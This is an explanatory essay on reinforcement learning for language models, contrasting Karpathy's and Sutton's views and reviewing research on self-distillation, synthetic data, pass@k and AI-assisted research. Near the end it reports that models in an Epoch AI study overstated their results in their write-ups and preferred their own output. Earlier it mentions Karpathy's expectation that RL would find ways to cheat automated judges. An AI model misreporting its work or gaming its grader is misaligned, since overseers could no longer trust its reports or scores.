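Karpathy bases his preferred remedy on how he thinks people learn. He told Patel that a person would never make hundreds of attempts at one problem, and after solving it would go back over the work and decide which parts had gone well. He thinks people use RL for simple motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, but hardly at all for thinking. He attributes much of what looks like learning in animals to evolution. A zebra, for example, runs within minutes of being born, without having learned how from rewards.

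Patel gave the example of someone who runs a business for ten years and learns a great deal, very little of it from finding out at the end whether the business succeeded.

In the August post, Karpathy sketched one alternative, "system prompt learning". The model would write down its lessons as text to read before later tasks. Training could later move those lessons into the weights, a bit like what sleep might do for people.

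The claim about people rests on everyday examples, and *How Can LLM RL Work* challenges part of it. A person picks up a simple Atari game in minutes, while RL from scratch needs an enormous amount of play. But the person already knows how to see and act, and needs only a small adjustment. A pretrained language model is in a similar position, and RL improves it quickly too. Some of the human advantage may therefore come from prior knowledge rather than a different way of learning. The objection does not weaken Karpathy's observation that people go back over their work and standard RL has no such step.

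### Learning from a review

Karpathy told Patel that he had begun to see papers on models reviewing their own attempts, though he had mostly read just the abstracts. He said nobody had convincingly shown the idea working at the scale of a leading lab. Researchers have since used it to get some solid results on smaller models.

The simplest version uses a teacher model. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published in the same month as the interview, the student model writes an attempt and a stronger model evaluates each token. The token's weight is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's. In one example, the student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the words that began the mistaken lines of thought. It didn't penalize the final wrong answer, because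 that answer followed naturally from what came before.

The same researchers used this method to measure how much extra computing power RL needs because it learns so little from each attempt. They trained a model by RL on maths problems, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for RL, and they estimated that it needed 50 to 100 times less computing power. But the copy relied on a teacher that RL had already trained. RL uses much of its computing power to find a good strategy, and distillation only passes on one that has already been found.

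Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, remove the separate teacher, which brings the method close to what Karpathy described. The model makes an attempt and gets feedback in words, such as an error message or a failed test. Then the same model re-reads its attempt with the feedback in view. The weight of each token is

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

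where $f$ is the feedback. If a token had a probability of 0.6 before the feedback and 0.06 after it, its weight is −2.3. Tokens about which the model hasn't changed its mind get zero. In a small demonstration, the model wrote a program to list the numbers from 1 to $n$, received the comment "Don't include n", and marked down the place in the code that set the end of the range.

On 131 recent programming-contest problems, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after standard RL and 48.8% after self-distillation. Self-distillation reached standard RL's final score with a quarter of the attempts. When the team averaged the token weights into one number per attempt, the method still beat standard RL, but by a smaller margin, so part of the gain came from richer feedback alone.

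Self-distillation also helped when the only feedback was right or wrong. In that case, the model compared a failed attempt with one of its own successful ones. Self-distillation averaged 70.2% across science questions and tool use, against 66.6% for standard RL, although standard RL did better in biology after five hours of training. Self-distilled models' answers were on average less than a third as long. In one chemistry example, the model trained by standard RL wrote 5,549 tokens, including 25 instances of "Wait", and got the answer wrong, while the self-distilled model got it right in 764 tokens. The difference in length is as one would expect, since standard RL does little to remove digressions that do no harm.

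The method depends on the model's ability to identify its own mistakes. The smallest Qwen3 model improved only slightly over standard RL, and an older model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with the method than with standard RL. The largest models in these comparisons had about 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the models Karpathy had in mind.

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) identifies two faults in this kind of self-distillation. Moving the model towards the feedback-reading teacher doesn't guarantee a higher reward, even if the teacher is better on average. Scoring each token separately can also miss the delayed consequences of an early decision, a milder form of the credit-assignment problem. The paper proposes a replacement, DistIL, which takes those later effects into account and comes with a proof of steady improvement.

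## Going beyond human data: his outlook and the results so far

In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that language models needed "three or four or five more" algorithmic advances of this kind. He accepted that RL could already take a model past its human data, since it can find solutions that a person might never come up with, but he didn't expect it to take models very far from what the internet contains.

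This doubt came partly from nanochat, a small ChatGPT-style system of about 8,000 lines of code that he had just written in a little over a month. Coding agents were not much use because he had written his own routine to synchronise eight graphics processors, and they kept trying to restore the standard component that most published code uses. He concluded that models are bad at code nobody has written before. Since AI research consists largely of such code, he expected slower progress than people who think AI will soon automate its own development. He suspected that models rely too heavily on what they have memorised, and wanted to remove most of it, leaving a "cognitive core" that can reason and look up facts. He guessed that a billion parameters might be enough.

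Developers could try training a model on text it wrote itself instead of text from the internet. Karpathy objected that this text is less varied than it looks. He said that ChatGPT has about three jokes. Each one seems fine by itself, and the repetition only becomes noticeable when you ask for a joke ten times. A model that trains on too much of its own writing gets worse.

Sampling alone can cause some of this. Suppose a model tells a certain joke 1% of the time, and its successor trains only on 100 of its jokes. There is a 37% chance that the joke isn't among them, in which case the successor can't learn it.

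The Next Web (2026) describes research for and against training models on model-written, or "synthetic", data. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models degrade when they train repeatedly on their own output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and their co-authors found that this happens when model-written text replaces human text, but not when the two accumulate together. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens. So this kind of collapse is avoidable, and Karpathy didn't insist that it was fundamental. He thought developers could probably reward variety, though a model pushed too far might drift into rare words or a language of its own.

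He also missed self-play. One model could set harder and harder problems for another to solve, but he hadn't seen anyone do this convincingly.

Karpathy estimated that useful agents were about a decade away. He meant agents you could hire like an employee or an intern, and models still lacked too many of the abilities this requires, including remembering what someone had told them. He based the estimate mostly on intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field, and also on his five years working on self-driving cars at Tesla. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine of reliability, and in his view each further nine (99%, 99.9%) takes as much work as the one before. Tesla got through two or three nines while he was there.

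### Ghosts and animals

Karpathy treats imitation as a flawed but workable starting point. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding RL, thinks it is the wrong place to start. Patel interviewed Sutton in September 2025 (*Richard Sutton*) and offered the usual defence, that imitation makes a model good enough to get some answers right and RL can take over from there.

Sutton didn't accept this. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. In his view, its training includes no goal, so nothing makes one response right and another wrong, and imitated text can't be a first guess at the truth if the system has no definition of truth. In RL, the right action is the one that brings reward. He made an exception for mathematics, where a model can have the goal of finding a proof, because he considers it closer to planning than to learning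 about the physical world.

Sutton also argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that methods built on human knowledge have repeatedly lost to methods that make better use of computation. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be harmful, but in practice it always has been. He guessed that this is because researchers get locked into it.

Karpathy (2025) conceded much of this in *Animals vs Ghosts*. People write the pretraining text, curate the fine-tuning examples and choose the RL environments, so nobody has a clean algorithm that learns from experience alone. But he doubted both examples people use to show that such an algorithm is possible. AlphaZero learned Go without human games, but Go is a closed world, which he calls "a harder version of tic tac toe". Animals start with what evolution gave them. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they use pretraining,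 which he calls "our crappy evolution", to give billions of parameters a workable start.

Karpathy sees language models as ghosts, imperfect replicas distilled from human documents. He thought further training might make them more like animals, or the two might end up as different as planes and birds. He did not claim to be very sure about any of this, and he said he was glad others were trying Sutton's approach.

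AlphaGo Zero's success without human games gives Sutton some support. But every game of Go produces a winner, even when the program moves at random, whereas a language model starting from random weights would hardly ever guess the right word. Sutton's learner wouldn't depend on rare rewards, though, because it also predicts what will happen next and compares that with what does happen, which gives it something to learn from at every moment. Karpathy and Sutton both want a rich signal besides reward, but they disagree about whether it should come from human writing or the machine's own experience.

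Sutton became more outspoken in 2026. In July he and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the company aims to build a trillion-parameter mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts. In the same source, Sutton said that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also called synthetic data "a big mistake", arguing that no simulation can capture other people's minds or the complexity of the world. As with collapse, the objection is weakest in mathematics and code, where a program can check what the model writes.

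Sutton's design leaves the choice of problems to the agent. In *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, 胡 (2026) reported from a July conference that the agent learns a skill for controlling each feature of its situation that matters, then uses those skills to plan in large steps. Sutton admitted that he can't build this design yet. At the same conference, he gave a 10% chance that people will understand intelligence at a deep level by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, according to 金 (2026) in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*.

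The two also view the AlphaGo years differently. Sutton told reporters that he was somewhat disappointed in the field because AlphaGo and AlphaZero had shown what learning from simulated experience could do, but the industry then spent years on human data (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*). Karpathy, who was at OpenAI when it trained agents on games, told Patel that this work was "a misstep". He thinks the agents came too early, before language models could give them a usable representation of the world.

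### Automating what can be verified

In a November 2025 post, reproduced in Willison (2026), Karpathy proposed that models will improve fastest at tasks they can practise. To practise a task, a model must be able to restart it, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic score for each one. In his review of the year that December, he called RLVR a major new stage of training.

By then his experience with coding agents had changed. He wrote in February 2026 that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". They could now work even on nanochat, where they had failed before. By March he had a system called autoresearch, in which a coding agent runs hundreds of experiments to find better ways of training nanochat. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, used a variant of it on Liquid, the company's software for filling in web page templates. About 120 automated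 experiments made Liquid 53% faster on its benchmark. The speed benchmark, together with 974 tests to catch anything the agent broke, meets all three of Karpathy's conditions.

He returned to the rule at a Sequoia event in April. Traditional computers automate what you can specify in code, he said, while "this latest round of LLMs can automate what you can verify" (transcript in Karpathy, 2026, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*). He attributed this to the huge RL environments in which leading labs train their models. But he added that the labs also have to care about the task. GPT-4 played much better chess than GPT-3.5, for example, because OpenAI had put a lot of chess into the pretraining data. A model that can restructure 100,000 lines of code may still advise you to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even though you need to bring the car.

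The added condition makes the rule more realistic and harder to refute. If models do badly at a checkable task, one can always reply that the labs haven't worked on it.

Some of what he said in April is hard to reconcile with what he said in October. He had told Patel in October that you wouldn't hire a model as an intern, but in April he said that agents "are like interns", with excellent recall and a need for supervision. One of his agents had matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address, although people often use different addresses for the two. His April judgement is more favourable, but he gave no new date for the decade estimate. He also said in April that almost anything can be made verifiable to some extent, and that a council of language models might judge writing reasonably well. In October he had expected RL to find a way to cheat almost any such judge, and he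 didn't explain what had changed.

He still found the code that agents wrote bloated and awkward. The agents couldn't help him simplify microGPT, his attempt to train a language model in as little code as possible. He suspected that RL doesn't reward good taste yet, and saw no fundamental obstacle to making it do so.

In May he joined Anthropic's pretraining team, which works on the imitation stage of training. Axios reported that he would help start a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research, the sort of research he had said models were worst at. In June, by then an Anthropic employee, he wrote that people could ask the company's Claude Fable 5 for almost any software, or even use it to "run giant research projects".

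### New abilities, or more reliable ones?

Karpathy's case for RL assumes that it can discover things. Many researchers suspect that it mostly makes a model more consistent at what it could already do. They test this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

In practice researchers draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of $k$ would include at least one of them:

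$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With $k=1$ this measures reliability. With $k$ in the hundreds it comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all. An invented example with two problems shows how the two can come apart:

| | Base model, 1 attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | After RL, 1 attempt | After RL, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 5% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
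| Problem B | 1% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 3% | 96% | 47.5% | 50% |

RL has made this model far more useful, but also unable to solve a problem it could once solve. The narrow straw helps explain this. In 85% of groups of 16 attempts at problem B, every attempt fails. All the attempts in such a group get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Meanwhile, training on other problems pulls the model towards the methods that work there.

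Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models when they compared models before and after RLVR in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts $k$ grew, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of science and maths questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. With 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, another base model solved every problem its trained version solved, plus four more.

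Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' correct answers on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and 1,024 blind guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. But when the team read solutions to some of the hardest problems, they found at least one sound chain of reasoning for most of the problems the base model had answered correctly. Base models also caught up on programming problems, where a guess won't pass the tests.

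Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could solve. In these experiments, models gained new abilities from imitation, while RL improved the ones they already had. This is roughly the opposite of what Karpathy's AlphaGo comparison would suggest.

*ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025), attributes the problem to short training. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including many logic puzzles. To keep its range of answers from narrowing too early, they penalised the model for moving away from a reference copy, and periodically replaced that copy with the current model. Its success rate on a single attempt rose by about 15 percentage points in maths and 55 in logic puzzles. The trained model also solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however often it tried.

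That is good evidence that RL can add something. But the gains at high $k$ were smallest where the starting model was already strong, and there were none on some maths tests, so *ProRL* partly confirms what Yue and colleagues found. Its starting model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it is a poor proxy for a model trained only on human text.

In a December 2025 experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue avoided this difficulty by pretraining small models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems, so that they knew exactly what each model had seen. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* reports that RL raised pass@128 when the practice problems were slightly beyond what pretraining had covered, but didn't help with problems that were already easy or far out of reach. Models could also apply their skills in a new kind of setting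 if about 1% of the pretraining data had included it, but not if almost none had.

RL can extend a model's abilities from the edge of what it already knows, but many of the 2025 experiments used problems that were too easy or too hard, which probably explains much of the disagreement. All of these training runs were tiny compared with those behind the leading models of 2026, so they can't show how far repeated rounds of RL might extend a model's abilities.

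### Proofs and research projects

In mathematics, models have gone well beyond human data. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved with AI assistance in November 2026. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson discussed that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The question, open since the late 1970s, concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. The determinant is easy to compute, but the new proofs show that no method can compute the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid.

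Nobody had written down such a proof, so no model can have copied one from the internet. Karpathy's October doubt about models doing work that departs from existing text is out of date for mathematics. His November rule holds up better. Both companies released versions of the VP ≠ VNP proof for Lean, a program that checks every step, and a checker like that can also score a model's practice attempts. But these results alone can't establish that RL, rather than another stage of training, made the proof possible. They also don't count against Sutton's view, because he had treated mathematics as a separate case.

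Models have done much worse at inventing training methods, which is close to the work Karpathy joined Anthropic to automate. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but the human method wasn't new to them and they still didn't fully solve the task.

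Anyone can measure whether a training method works, so a lack of checking doesn't fully explain this. But each measurement takes a lot of computing, so the task fails Karpathy's condition that a model be able to make many attempts. Autoresearch avoided this problem by using a very small model. The task is also only one example, and people find it hard too.

In a broader study, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the employee standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

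On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Karpathy complained of similar problems in far less capable models in October 2025. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for his suggestion that language models could judge work that a program can't check.
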